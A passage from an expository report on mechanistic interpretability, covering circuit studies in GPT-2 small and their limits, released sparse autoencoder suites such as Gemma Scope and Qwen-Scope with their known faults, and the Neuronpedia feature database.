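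Hanna and colleagues tested their circuit on new wordings. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a bare list of increasing years it recovered 67.8%, but adding one MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3%. So the model reused the circuit, sometimes with additional components.

The same tests showed that the name "greater-than circuit" overstates what the circuit does, which the first template alone would not have revealed. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small used the same circuit and predicted a start year after 1732, which is impossible. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeated 32, using a different set of components. The circuit seems to respond to certain kinds of sentence about ranges, whether or not the answer should be larger.

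*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) examines how the model chooses between "Alice walks" and "Alice and Bob walk". It found that a small fraction of the model's components came close to the full model's performance on the basic task, but that more complex sentences needed substantially more of them.

Most of these scores are averages, which can hide individual sentences where the circuit and the model disagree badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs with the largest disagreements in the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring circuits. They compared the full range of next-token predictions, not only the two candidate answers. For the indirect-object and docstring circuits, they found bad mismatches even among ordinary inputs from the original tasks. A circuit with a good average may therefore be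 adequate for describing a model's typical behaviour, but guaranteeing that behaviour requires knowing about the exceptions.

### How much depends on the measurement

The scores also depend on choices that a newcomer might copy from a tutorial without thinking. To switch off a head, a researcher can set its output to zero or replace it with an average. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's usual output. With an average, the researcher must also choose which sentences to average over. One name always occurs twice in the original sentences, so averaging over them would leave useful information about the duplicate in heads that were supposed to be off. The researchers therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

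A worse explanation can even get a better faithfulness score. For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of about half the size, without the backup heads and the two heads that push against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. Leaving out heads that lower the logit difference presumably made up for other missing parts. Only the completeness tests showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, and under the most demanding search both circuits did about equally badly.

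Even the model's measured accuracy on the task varies between studies. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time in Wang and colleagues' sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% and calls this within the expected range. The gap may come from different prompts or from a stricter definition of success, since the model can score the right name above the wrong one but give some other word, such as "the", a higher score than either.

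In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn that switching from logits to probabilities can change which components look most important, and that some replacement activations put the model in a state it would never reach on real text, so an apparent effect may be an artefact of the intervention. A newcomer can check for both problems by repeating the patching with a different measure and a different set of corrupted prompts. This takes an afternoon at most for GPT-2 small with TransformerLens, so a study has little reason to report only one combination.

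### Two accounts of one mechanism

Researchers can disagree about a mechanism even in networks far smaller than GPT-2. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network takes two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

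Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks convert each rearrangement into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks sort rearrangements into families called cosets and combine information about which cosets contain the answer. Both papers passed peer review. Lan and colleagues cite them as a warning because each looked credible alone and readers had no agreed way to choose between them.

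Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross resolved much of the conflict in a paper that MATS lists among its participants' research. They found that each account was partly right, and that differences in method had made the two hard to compare. They also described a symmetry in the networks that was absent from both accounts, in which certain regular changes to one input produce matching changes in the network's internal values.

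They tested the new explanation much more strictly than a faithfulness score would, by turning it into a mathematical proof of how accurate a given network must be. If the explanation captures the mechanism, the proof can skip most of the work of trying every pair of inputs. For 45% of the networks they trained, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, and checking it took a third of the time needed to try all 14,400 pairs. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. The new one is evidently incomplete too, since it didn't guarantee 95% accuracy for the other 55% of the networks.

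The correction partly supports making the field easier to enter, since corrections are a form of progress and a mentoring programme for newcomers helped produce this one. But the networks were tiny, so the researchers could compare their explanations with the correct answer for every possible input. GPT-2 small accepts far too many sentences for that, so a wrong explanation of one of its circuits could go uncorrected for much longer.

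### From one model to others

A circuit in GPT-2 small is of limited interest if no other model has it, and the evidence on whether others do is mixed. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and again found a small number of heads with a direct effect on the answer, but some of them did not attend to the names. Nanda noted on his list that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size as GPT-2 small from a different developer, seemed to do the task largely with its MLPs. If so, the best-known circuit in the field doesn't extend to the nearest comparable model. The docstring task is a milder example of models differing. Among Nanda's attention-only models, the four-layer one learned the task but the three-layer one did not, although three-layer models with MLPs did.

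Studies of training are more encouraging. Trott cites work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed several circuits through the training of Pythia, a family of open models in different sizes. The circuits developed similarly in small and large models. Across several studies, specialised circuits tend to start forming after the model has seen 2 to 10 billion tokens.

Part of the difficulty is that "the same circuit" can mean several things. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 9 in layer 9 to do the same job in two models. Trott proposes five ways in which components of different models might correspond:

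| Kind of correspondence | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job, wherever it is |
| Positional | The component is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Developmental | It appears at a similar point in training |
| Relational | It works with the same kinds of other components |
| Configurational | It occupies a similar region in the space of weights or activations |

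Induction heads do well on the first four. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and at similar times, and always work with a head that attends to the previous token. Trott suggests two reasons. First, their job is defined by the tokens a model processes, not by a concept that people brought to it. Second, detecting that a sequence has occurred before helps predict almost any text, so training favors heads that do it.

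By this reasoning, many circuits that newcomers studied were poor candidates for general findings. "Indirect object" is a category from grammar, and sentences with two names and a gift make up a small part of ordinary text. Parts of the indirect-object circuit may generalize better than the whole. Heads that detect repeated tokens or copy a token to the output are useful in many tasks, so a researcher could reasonably look for them in another model without expecting to find all 26 heads in the same arrangement.

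In the Pythia models Trott studied, heads that attend to the previous token appeared somewhat earlier in larger models and became more selective, so even the correspondence in timing was only approximate. The framework doesn't specify how similar models must be for a finding to carry over, and Trott tested it on only one simple kind of head in one family of models. It is useful in practice because researchers who apply it must state what they expect to find in other models, which others can then check on a laptop.

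### Casper's objections

In early 2023, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, published a long critique of this style of research. He thought the timing mattered because organisations were trying to bring many junior researchers into the field.

His first complaint was about cherry-picking: papers on circuits rarely explained why a particular task had been chosen, so readers could not tell whether the researchers had tried a dozen and written up the one that worked. Nanda had a similar worry about a hackathon project that found a neuron predicting the word "an". He was impressed by how cleanly it had worked out, and asked how many things the team had tried. A newcomer with fast tools can look at hundreds of heads and neurons in a weekend, and some will look meaningful by chance.

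Casper's second complaint was that the tasks were toy problems. A person could already write a procedure to solve each one, which made it much easier to guess what the network was doing. People use neural networks for problems where they can't write the procedure. Casper expected dangerous failures in advanced systems to be of that kind, so he doubted that practice on easy cases would help much. Each small result also took a great deal of expert labour.

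Finally, he argued that the research had not produced tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. He wrote that finding a set of components that performs a task is not impressive by itself, because other researchers had got networks to perform tasks just by deleting the parameters that didn't help. Searching for a high-scoring subnetwork may therefore create a mechanism instead of discovering the one the model uses.

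This last point is serious, but the better studies partly address it. Hanna and colleagues tested other circuits of similar size and location. Those that broke the path from the start year through the heads and MLPs to the output did very badly, and the circuits improved as they overlapped more with the original. An arbitrary set of components evidently won't work, but the comparison doesn't rule out a cleverly chosen alternative, and few weekend projects include even this much testing. Casper himself praised Wang and colleagues' removal tests and said their work came closest to a competitive use, though he noted that their circuit left some of the behaviour unexplained.

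The comments on Casper's post were mostly about details. One reader defended generating images to show what a vision neuron responds to, because such images can reveal which aspect of a photograph matters. Casper agreed that they were a useful supplement to real examples. Another reader thought Casper's demand for fully automatic explanations was too strict, and that it would be enough for the human work to grow much more slowly than the network.

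The broader defence, which Nanda had already made in his list of problems, is that small cases build methods and train people. He argued that the indirect-object study had led to better patching techniques and revealed that models have backup components, and that a well-understood circuit lets researchers test quicker methods against a known answer. He was clearly right about methods. Hanna and colleagues used path patching within months, and researchers still test automatic circuit-finding methods on the indirect-object task. The claim about training is plausible, but a person can learn to patch activations without learning to doubt the results. Casper objected to exploratory work taking up most of the field's effort, though he did not want it to stop. Small studies meet that objection only once the methods or researchers they produce are put to work on a harder problem.

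### Why so many people studied GPT-2

Newcomers kept studying GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, even as developers released far more capable open models. TransformerLens made this easy, but it can't be the whole reason. Hanna and colleagues used a different library, rust-circuit, and still chose GPT-2 small because its size made detailed work practical. They then had to design a task around its weaknesses, including that it splits some years into two tokens but not others. TransformerLens users also had alternatives. Nanda estimated that a free Colab notebook could run the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as GPT-2 small. For tasks involving code, he recommended GPT-Neo, Pythia or his own models because OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 on code.

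Nanda did, however, advise beginners to look for the smallest model that could do a task, and warned them that large models were slow and expensive to work with. Once Redwood had published its circuit, newcomers had another reason to stay with small models, because they could start from working code and compare each result with a known one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, from May 2026, gives similar reasons for returning to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, all of them about convenience rather than the importance of GPT-2. The model gets some prompts right and others wrong, the answer is a single token, the template is easy to vary, and there is an existing literature to compare with.

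Convenience is a good reason to study a small model if it can stand in for larger ones. Wang and colleagues compared their work to biologists' use of model organisms, which has produced findings that hold for other species. But biologists know a good deal about what flies and mice share with people, while the GPT-Neo case suggests that two language models of the same size may not share even a single circuit.

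Some of what researchers found may be specific to GPT-2 small. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained very small models only on the name task. A model with two layers and one head per layer did about as well as one with more heads. The task therefore requires far fewer than the 26 heads in Redwood's circuit, and many of those heads are probably there because of everything else GPT-2 small had to learn.

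## Released sparse autoencoders, from GPT-2 to Gemma Scope 2

Newcomers' circuit studies described GPT-2 in terms of the attention heads, MLP layers and neurons defined in its code. These parts are often hard to interpret, because one head can do several jobs and one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn different parts from the model's activations. Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes much more storage and computing power than patching heads does. From early 2024, people who had trained SAEs began to release them for anyone to load in a notebook.

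### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

The most common explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the same space. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises this hypothesis.

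Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model must represent three features. It can use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. All three features change the first neuron's value, so identifying which are present requires reading both neurons. If only the first feature is active, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative numbers leaves only the first feature. With two features active, the method still finds the right pair, at half strength. With all three active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. This is plausible for language, since any particular topic, such as presidents or Python, is absent from most sentences.

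In a real model there are thousands of dimensions and nobody knows the directions in advance. An SAE learns them from examples. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the version that Google used for its two large releases, in 2024 and 2025. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a score *z* for each of *M* features, where *M* is much larger than the number of dimensions. A function called JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the scores that remain:

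z = W_enc x + b_enc

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each *d* is one direction in the dictionary, and *f* is how strongly that feature is active. The SAE learns a separate threshold *θ* for each feature. With a threshold of 0.4, a score of 0.3 becomes 0 and a score of 0.9 stays 0.9. Some SAEs use a simpler rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* highest scores for every token, while JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

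Training minimises the sum of two costs:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × L0

The first is the squared error of the reconstruction. L0 is the number of active features, and *λ* sets the exchange rate between the two. Activating one more feature is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by more than *λ*. A high *λ* therefore gives short descriptions that lose more of the activation, and a low one gives longer, more accurate descriptions. (L0 changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient, and the training procedure substitutes an approximate one.)

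No term in this loss measures meaning. People or another language model label each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most. Researchers use the method in the hope that a description with few active parts will also be readable.

Researchers commonly measure the reconstruction error in two ways. They calculate the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to explain, or they replace the original activation with the reconstruction in the running model and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. Neither method shows whether the features are useful, or better than a simple baseline such as a probe. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. The technical paper on Google's second release, a year later, repeats the sentence almost word for word.

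### Joseph Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2

In February 2024 Joseph Bloom, a MATS participant, released 12 SAEs, one for the residual stream at each layer of GPT-2 small (Bloom, 2024, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*). Each SAE has about 25,000 features, or 32 for every dimension of the stream. One feature in layer 2 makes the model more likely to predict presidents' first names, and one in layer 5 responds to short phrases of thanks or apology.

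The SAE for the first layer used an average of 12 features per token and explained 99% of the variance, while the SAE for the last layer used 59 and explained 93%. GPT-2's loss was about 3.3 with its own activations, 3.32 when the first SAE's reconstruction replaced them, and 3.57 with the last SAE's reconstruction. Bloom compared this test to sequencing a bacterium's DNA and putting it back, where a bacterium that does badly shows that something is wrong with the sequencer.

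Training SAEs had recently become cheap, at least for a model this small. Bloom had needed about 20 hours and perhaps $10 on a rented graphics processor to train an SAE with 50,000 features. By the time of the release, training one with 25,000 features took about three hours. At the same hourly price, training all 12 SAEs would cost roughly $18.

Bloom initially credited much of the speed-up to "ghost gradients", an extra loss term meant to revive dead features (those that never activate). Because the code was public, a reader was able to point out a mistake in his implementation within a day of the release. Bloom ran further experiments and found that the term had not been working as intended, but that the SAEs were still quite good. There were few dead features largely because he had made the dictionaries smaller.

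Bloom described his code at the time as "pretty crazy". It grew into SAELens, a free library that he maintained with David Chanin. According to the *SAE Lens* README, the library can be used to train SAEs, analyse them, or download ones that others have trained. Downloading an SAE takes a few lines of code. In the example on the model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the user names a release and an SAE within it, and receives the SAE with its settings. A newcomer can then feed it activations from TransformerLens. Other groups soon added more dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists four further sets between March and July 2024, including one from OpenAI and one from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

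### What a full set costs for a larger model

Gemma 2 2B, a Google model released in 2024, has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Its residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. An SAE with 16,384 features needs an encoder and a decoder of 2,304 × 16,384 numbers each, along with a bias and a threshold for every feature and a bias for every dimension:

2 × (2,304 × 16,384) + 2 × 16,384 + 2,304 = 75,532,544 parameters

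At four bytes each, the SAE's parameters take up about 302 megabytes, which fits easily on a free Colab machine. Someone with modest equipment can therefore use an SAE of this size and could in principle train one, though supplying the training data would be the hard part.

A token of text takes up a few bytes, but its activation at one site in Gemma 2 2B takes up 9,216 bytes (2,304 dimensions at 4 bytes each). Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their smallest SAEs, which have 16,384 features, on 4 billion tokens, or about 37 terabytes of activations. They covered three sites in each of the model's 26 layers: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. The smallest SAEs alone would therefore require 78 sets of activations, or about 2,900 terabytes. Together, these 78 SAEs would have almost 6 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Gemma 2 2B.

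Most of the larger dictionaries took 8 billion tokens. For Gemma 2 9B, whose stream has 3,584 dimensions and which has 42 layers, the calculation for one site is:

8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 terabytes ≈ 104 TiB

Lieberum and colleagues report about 100 tebibytes (TiB) of data per site. A tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes, and a pebibyte (PiB) is 1,024 TiB. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 126 sites gives 12.8 PiB, and the same calculation for the 2B model adds 5.1 PiB, assuming the attention outputs have the same dimension as the residual stream. The total, 17.9 PiB, is slightly above the reported 17 PiB. Using the rounded 100 TiB instead gives 17.2 PiB. Some longer runs, a third model and spare data raised the amount stored to about 20 PiB.

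Bloom kept a buffer of activations from about 500,000 tokens rather than storing the full set, and had GPT-2 generate more whenever half the buffer had been used. This takes hardly any disk space, but the model has to process the text again for every new training run. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to train many SAEs on the same activations, and calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again.

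Eight of Google's TPU v3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for a 131,072-feature SAE in 45 milliseconds, so training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours. Training one SAE at each of the 126 sites in the 9B model takes more than four months on the same chips for a single setting of *λ*, and the team released about five settings on average. The whole project used over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, an amount that few universities and no newcomers could have matched.

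### Gemma Scope and its successor

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. The main release contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, many of them probably duplicates. Including versions with different sparsity, there were over 2,000 SAEs. The reported total of "hundreds of billions" of parameters looks right, since the SAEs' dimensions and widths imply about 200 billion for one version of each.

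Before Gemma Scope, published SAEs for modern models had mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer, and some of the best-known were for private models. Complete coverage lets researchers follow a computation from layer to layer. Lieberum and colleagues also released SAEs of increasing width for one layer of each of the two smaller models, to let others study how a dictionary changes as it grows.

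Google followed the first Gemma Scope with a much larger set for Gemma 3 on 19 December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the official announcement, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for the first release. By then the team had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but still hoped the tools would be useful to others.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
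|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
| Layers | All of 2B and 9B, three of 27B | All, in every model |
| Features per SAE on every layer | 16,384, plus 65,536 (2B) or 131,072 (9B) | About 16,000 and 262,000 |
| Features per SAE on selected layers | Up to about 1 million | Up to about 1 million |
| L0 | Several levels, depending on *λ* | Targets of 10 and 100 on every layer; 10, 50 and 150 on four layers |
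| Chat models | 9B only, three layers | Every model, every layer |
| Transcoders | One set, for 2B | Every layer of every model |
| Reported cost | About 20 PiB of activations; over 20% of GPT-3's training compute | About 110 petabytes of data; over 1 trillion parameters trained |

The chat SAEs may matter most to people who study safety, because jailbreaks and refusals concern chat models. In 2024 Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also worked on the chat version. The base SAEs raised the chat model's loss only slightly more than SAEs trained for it did, but they reconstructed its activations less accurately. The few chat SAEs in that release were trained on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) took real user prompts from two public collections, had the Gemma models answer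 them, and continued training the base SAEs on those conversations.

The penalty also changed. In the first release, the team chose *λ* and did not set L0 directly. McDougall and colleagues instead penalised the squared distance between L0 and a target, so that SAEs from different layers use similar numbers of features and are easier to compare. Features active on more than 10% of tokens are usually harder to interpret, so an additional penalty eliminated them. The team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the 262,000-feature SAEs with an L0 between 30 and 60 for most purposes.

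The release also has far more transcoders, sparse networks that imitate what an MLP layer does instead of reconstructing a single activation. An SAE describes the state of the model at one point, while a transcoder also connects what goes into the MLP to what comes out, which makes it the better tool for tracing circuits. Many of the new ones are "skip" transcoders, which add a plain linear map from input to output:

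ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

The linear map models the simple part of the MLP's computation, so the features only have to model the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that adding the linear map improved reconstruction at the same L0.

Gemma Scope 2 also includes dictionaries that cover several layers at once, because a model may spread a single feature across layers, and separate SAEs would then find only pieces of it. These dictionaries take a lot of compute. Every model has a version that covers four layers, but only the 270M and 1B models have transcoders that span all layers.

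### Dictionaries for Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma 4

The Gemma releases made Gemma 2 and 3 obvious choices for SAE research, much as Redwood's circuit had done for GPT-2 small. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained Llama Scope, a suite of SAEs, on every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the research group EleutherAI also released SAEs for that model. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* released the SAEs used in the company's commercial interpretability service. The 70B model is more than twice the size of the largest Gemma model.

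Alibaba's Qwen Team followed in May 2026 with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models, with up to about 128,000 features and an L0 of 50 or 100. Six of the models are base models. Three of the seven have more than 25 billion parameters, and two of those are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In June, He and colleagues, also mostly at Alibaba, described a set for the chat versions of three smaller Qwen models and planned to release it in the following months. They used 14 graphics processors and described a comprehensive suite as highly resource-intensive. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, they covered only the first nine layers.

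Smaller groups and individuals have also produced sets of SAEs, with narrower coverage. Chanin and others used computing time left over at the end of a MATS programme to train SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. They did not tune the settings aggressively, according to *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*. In May 2026, Chanin released an SAE for OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page, Chanin also released a set for Gemma 4 in June. OLMo is attractive for this work because its developers publish its training data as well as its weights. Neuronpedia's *Olmo-3-1125-32B* page lists an SAE by Bartosz Cywinski for the larger 32B version, and *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* covers a version that reasons at length before answering.

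Shaw's *gemma-loupe* (2026) provides SAEs for all 35 text layers of Gemma 4 E2B, a model that also handles images and sound. According to the model card, the SAEs don't cover the image and sound layers, and their training text was all English. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* announced SAEs for all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, each with 43,008 features. By the same arithmetic as before, these SAEs together have nearly 28 billion parameters. Kruger had both Claude and GPT-4o label 50 features in each layer, or 3,000 out of 2.6 million.

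By 2026, a small team could train a full set of sparse autoencoders for one site, though generally with less training data, fewer versions and less checking than Google could manage. For most users, judging whether a set was any good had become the harder problem.

### Faults that the sparsity penalty encourages

Several known faults of SAEs follow from the loss function. The loss adds a penalty of *λ* for every active feature, so training favors any arrangement that represents the same activation with fewer active features, whether or not the model's own features are arranged that way.

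*Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several specialised ones in a larger dictionary. It also describes feature composition, in which the SAE merges separate concepts, such as using a single "red triangle" feature instead of one for "red" and one for "triangle".

Feature absorption is the most troublesome problem. The paper's example is a feature that activates on every word starting with E except "Elephant". The dictionary also has a feature for elephants, whose direction can include the "starts with E" component. Because the SAE is trained to activate few features, it leaves the general feature off when "Elephant" appears. Someone who looks at the examples that activate the general feature sees only words starting with E and reasonably concludes that it detects them. Exceptions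 like "Elephant" don't appear in the list because they don't activate the feature.

All three problems get worse as dictionaries grow, even though larger dictionaries also reconstruct better. He and colleagues found that their 65,000-feature SAEs for attention outputs recovered the model's performance less reliably than their 16,000-feature ones at the same L0. They suggested splitting and absorption as the reason but did not test this.

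Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, addresses absorption by training nested dictionaries. The first group of features has to reconstruct the activation alone, the first two groups have to reconstruct it together, and so on. A general feature in the first group still has to fire on the word "elephant" when the last group has a specialised feature for it, because otherwise the first group would reconstruct that word badly. Google used a version of this for Gemma Scope 2. The official announcement says that it "resolves certain flaws" in the first release, whereas the team's own post claims only that it helps to reduce absorption. McDougall and colleagues also list as an open question whether it solves feature splitting.

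Dead features, which never activate, are a simpler fault. In Bloom's SAE for the first layer of GPT-2, 20% of the 24,576 features were dead, or nearly 5,000. They waste computing power but are unlikely to mislead anyone. Later methods have largely fixed the problem, and the Qwen Team reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its SAEs.

### Different seeds, different features

An SAE starts training from random numbers set by a seed. If its features were simply the model's own, two SAEs trained with the same data and settings but different seeds should find the same ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which about 70% of the features differed between two runs on Llama 3 8B. A dictionary is therefore better understood as one of many workable descriptions of the activations. Its features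 can still be meaningful, since other work that Delisle and Tan cite found that groups of features from different runs mostly cover the same parts of the activation space, even when the individual directions don't match.

Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each of ten models and ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, while about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have had no match. Delisle and Tan had expected important features to be more consistent than the rest.

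Delisle and Tan traced this to massive activations, a few enormous values that many models produce, often at the start of a text. These stretch the data so much that a single direction accounts for most of the variance. That direction can be built from others in endless ways, and each SAE learns a different combination. Removing one of the component features does a lot of damage, so these features rank at the top. Gemma 2 is much less affected, with matches for 87% of the top 50 features in the 2B model and 92% in the 9B model. All these SAEs were small and each was trained on only 5 million tokens, so the exact figures may not apply to the released suites.

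The same direction can make an SAE's reconstruction look better than it is. If one direction holds a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then:

error outside that direction ≈ reported error ÷ (1 − w)

If one direction accounts for 90% of the variance (*w* = 0.9), an SAE that explains 99% of the total variance misses 10% of the variance outside that direction. Delisle and Tan's SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

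Delisle and Tan also checked released suites. In the first Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 set, the error outside the main direction was 2 to 5% higher than the total error. In Gemma Scope 2 it was typically about twice the total, and in Qwen-Scope almost 100 times the total. The Qwen-Scope comparison is a little unfair, because the Qwen Team had left extremely large activations out of the training data. When Delisle and Tan excluded roughly the most extreme 0.8%, the gap nearly disappeared. The Qwen Team didn't publish its cutoff, so users have to guess which tokens the SAEs can handle.

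### How a flaw in a shared suite enters later studies

Before 2024, a mistake in training an SAE typically spoiled one study, but a mistake in Gemma Scope can affect everyone who downloads it. Suppose its feature for words starting with E doesn't activate on "Elephant". Steering with that feature, building a detector from it and tracing a circuit through it will then all have the same gap. The results will agree and look like independent confirmation, although they all depend on one training run. A feature missing from the SAE is even harder to notice, because no study that uses the SAE can find it.

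The training data has similar effects. Lieberum and colleagues found that Gemma Scope did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because its training text was mostly English. If a study finds few features for Finnish grammar in Gemma 2, that result may reflect the SAEs more than the model. Gemma Scope's training data also left out the marker at the start of each text, so a user who doesn't skip that position gets features the SAE never learned to assign there.

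SAEs trained on a base model can fail on its chat version, although researchers had good evidence from Gemma 2 that they transfer. The model card *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* reports such a failure with Gemma 4 E4B, using base-model SAEs from the organisation Decode Research. The share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average, was about −1,008, −268 and −69 at layers 7, 21 and 35. At layer 7, the squared error was about a thousand times that of guessing the average. The SAEs would still have returned a list of active features for every token, with labels that looked normal. Training them on the chat model for about 25 million more tokens fixed the problem.

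A few lines of code were enough to detect that failure, and measuring reconstruction error on one's own texts is a sensible first step with any downloaded SAE. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal absorption or differences between seeds. To check for those, a researcher can repeat the analysis with another dictionary for the same model and see whether the finding holds. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for this purpose, but only for one combination of width and L0 at a few layers of each model. Gemma 2 2B has SAEs from both Google and Chanin's group, made with different methods. Many other models have only one set, so a researcher would have to train the second dictionary, though doing so for a single layer no longer requires a large laboratory.

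## Neuronpedia, nnsight and NDIF: research without owning a GPU

Released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) saved outsiders from having to train their own. People still had to work out what thousands of features responded to, and they needed a computer that could run the model. A free Colab notebook is enough for Gemma 2 2B, but not for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, slightly more than ten 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs) can hold.

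Two free services deal with these problems. Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up features and test them. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, keeps large models loaded on shared machines, and researchers experiment on these models through a free library called nnsight.

### From a game to a public database

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recalls that it soon became a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players explained what neurons responded to, and a language model scored their explanations. Lin hoped to use the best ones to train models to explain neurons accurately. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's.

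The other half did not, so GPT-4 was about as good as a typical submission. People could evidently improve on it, but never at the necessary scale, since Joseph Bloom's 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small alone have almost 300,000 features.

In early 2024 Lin closed the game and, with Bloom setting the direction, turned the site into a host for SAEs. He released its code and data on 31 March 2025, so anyone can now run a private copy, for instance to examine an unpublished SAE. At the time of the release, the site covered 11 models and held more than 60 million features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models as of late 2026. The site hosts attribution graphs and newer tools that turn activations into text, some of them developed with Anthropic. All of these work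 in a browser because Neuronpedia runs the models on its own machines, and researchers can also call the same functions from code.

### What a feature page contains

Feature 6628 in Bloom's SAE for the first layer of GPT-2 small is a typical Neuronpedia entry. It has two automatic labels, "phrases related to validation or errors" from GPT-3.5-turbo and "terms indicating invalidity or errors" from GPT-4o-mini.

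The labels sound alike, but one can't be quite right, because this SAE reads the residual stream before the first layer adds to it. At that point each token's vector depends only on the token and its position, so the feature cannot respond to a phrase. A newcomer who knew where the SAE was attached could work this out without running anything.

A feature's page also shows the texts that activate it most. To find them, someone runs the model and the SAE over a large sample of text, records the feature's activation on every token, and keeps the passages with the highest values. Shading marks the tokens where the feature was active.

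Another list shows the output words that the feature promotes. If *d* is the feature's direction and *u* is the vector the model uses to calculate a given token's logit, then the feature's direct effect on that logit is proportional to the dot product:

direct effect = d · u

The tokens with the largest products come first in the list. This calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output, so it is most informative for features in late layers. All 12 layers of GPT-2 small lie between feature 6628 and the output, so its list may have little to do with the feature's eventual effect.

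A text box lets users test a feature on their own sentences. The site runs the model and the SAE and displays the activation on each token. For feature 6628, an obvious test is to type "valid" and "invalid", because one label mentions validation and the other invalidity. Such tests are most useful for finding exceptions, which the top texts can't reveal. For example, typing "Elephant" shows whether a feature labelled "words starting with E" fails to activate on that word because of absorption.

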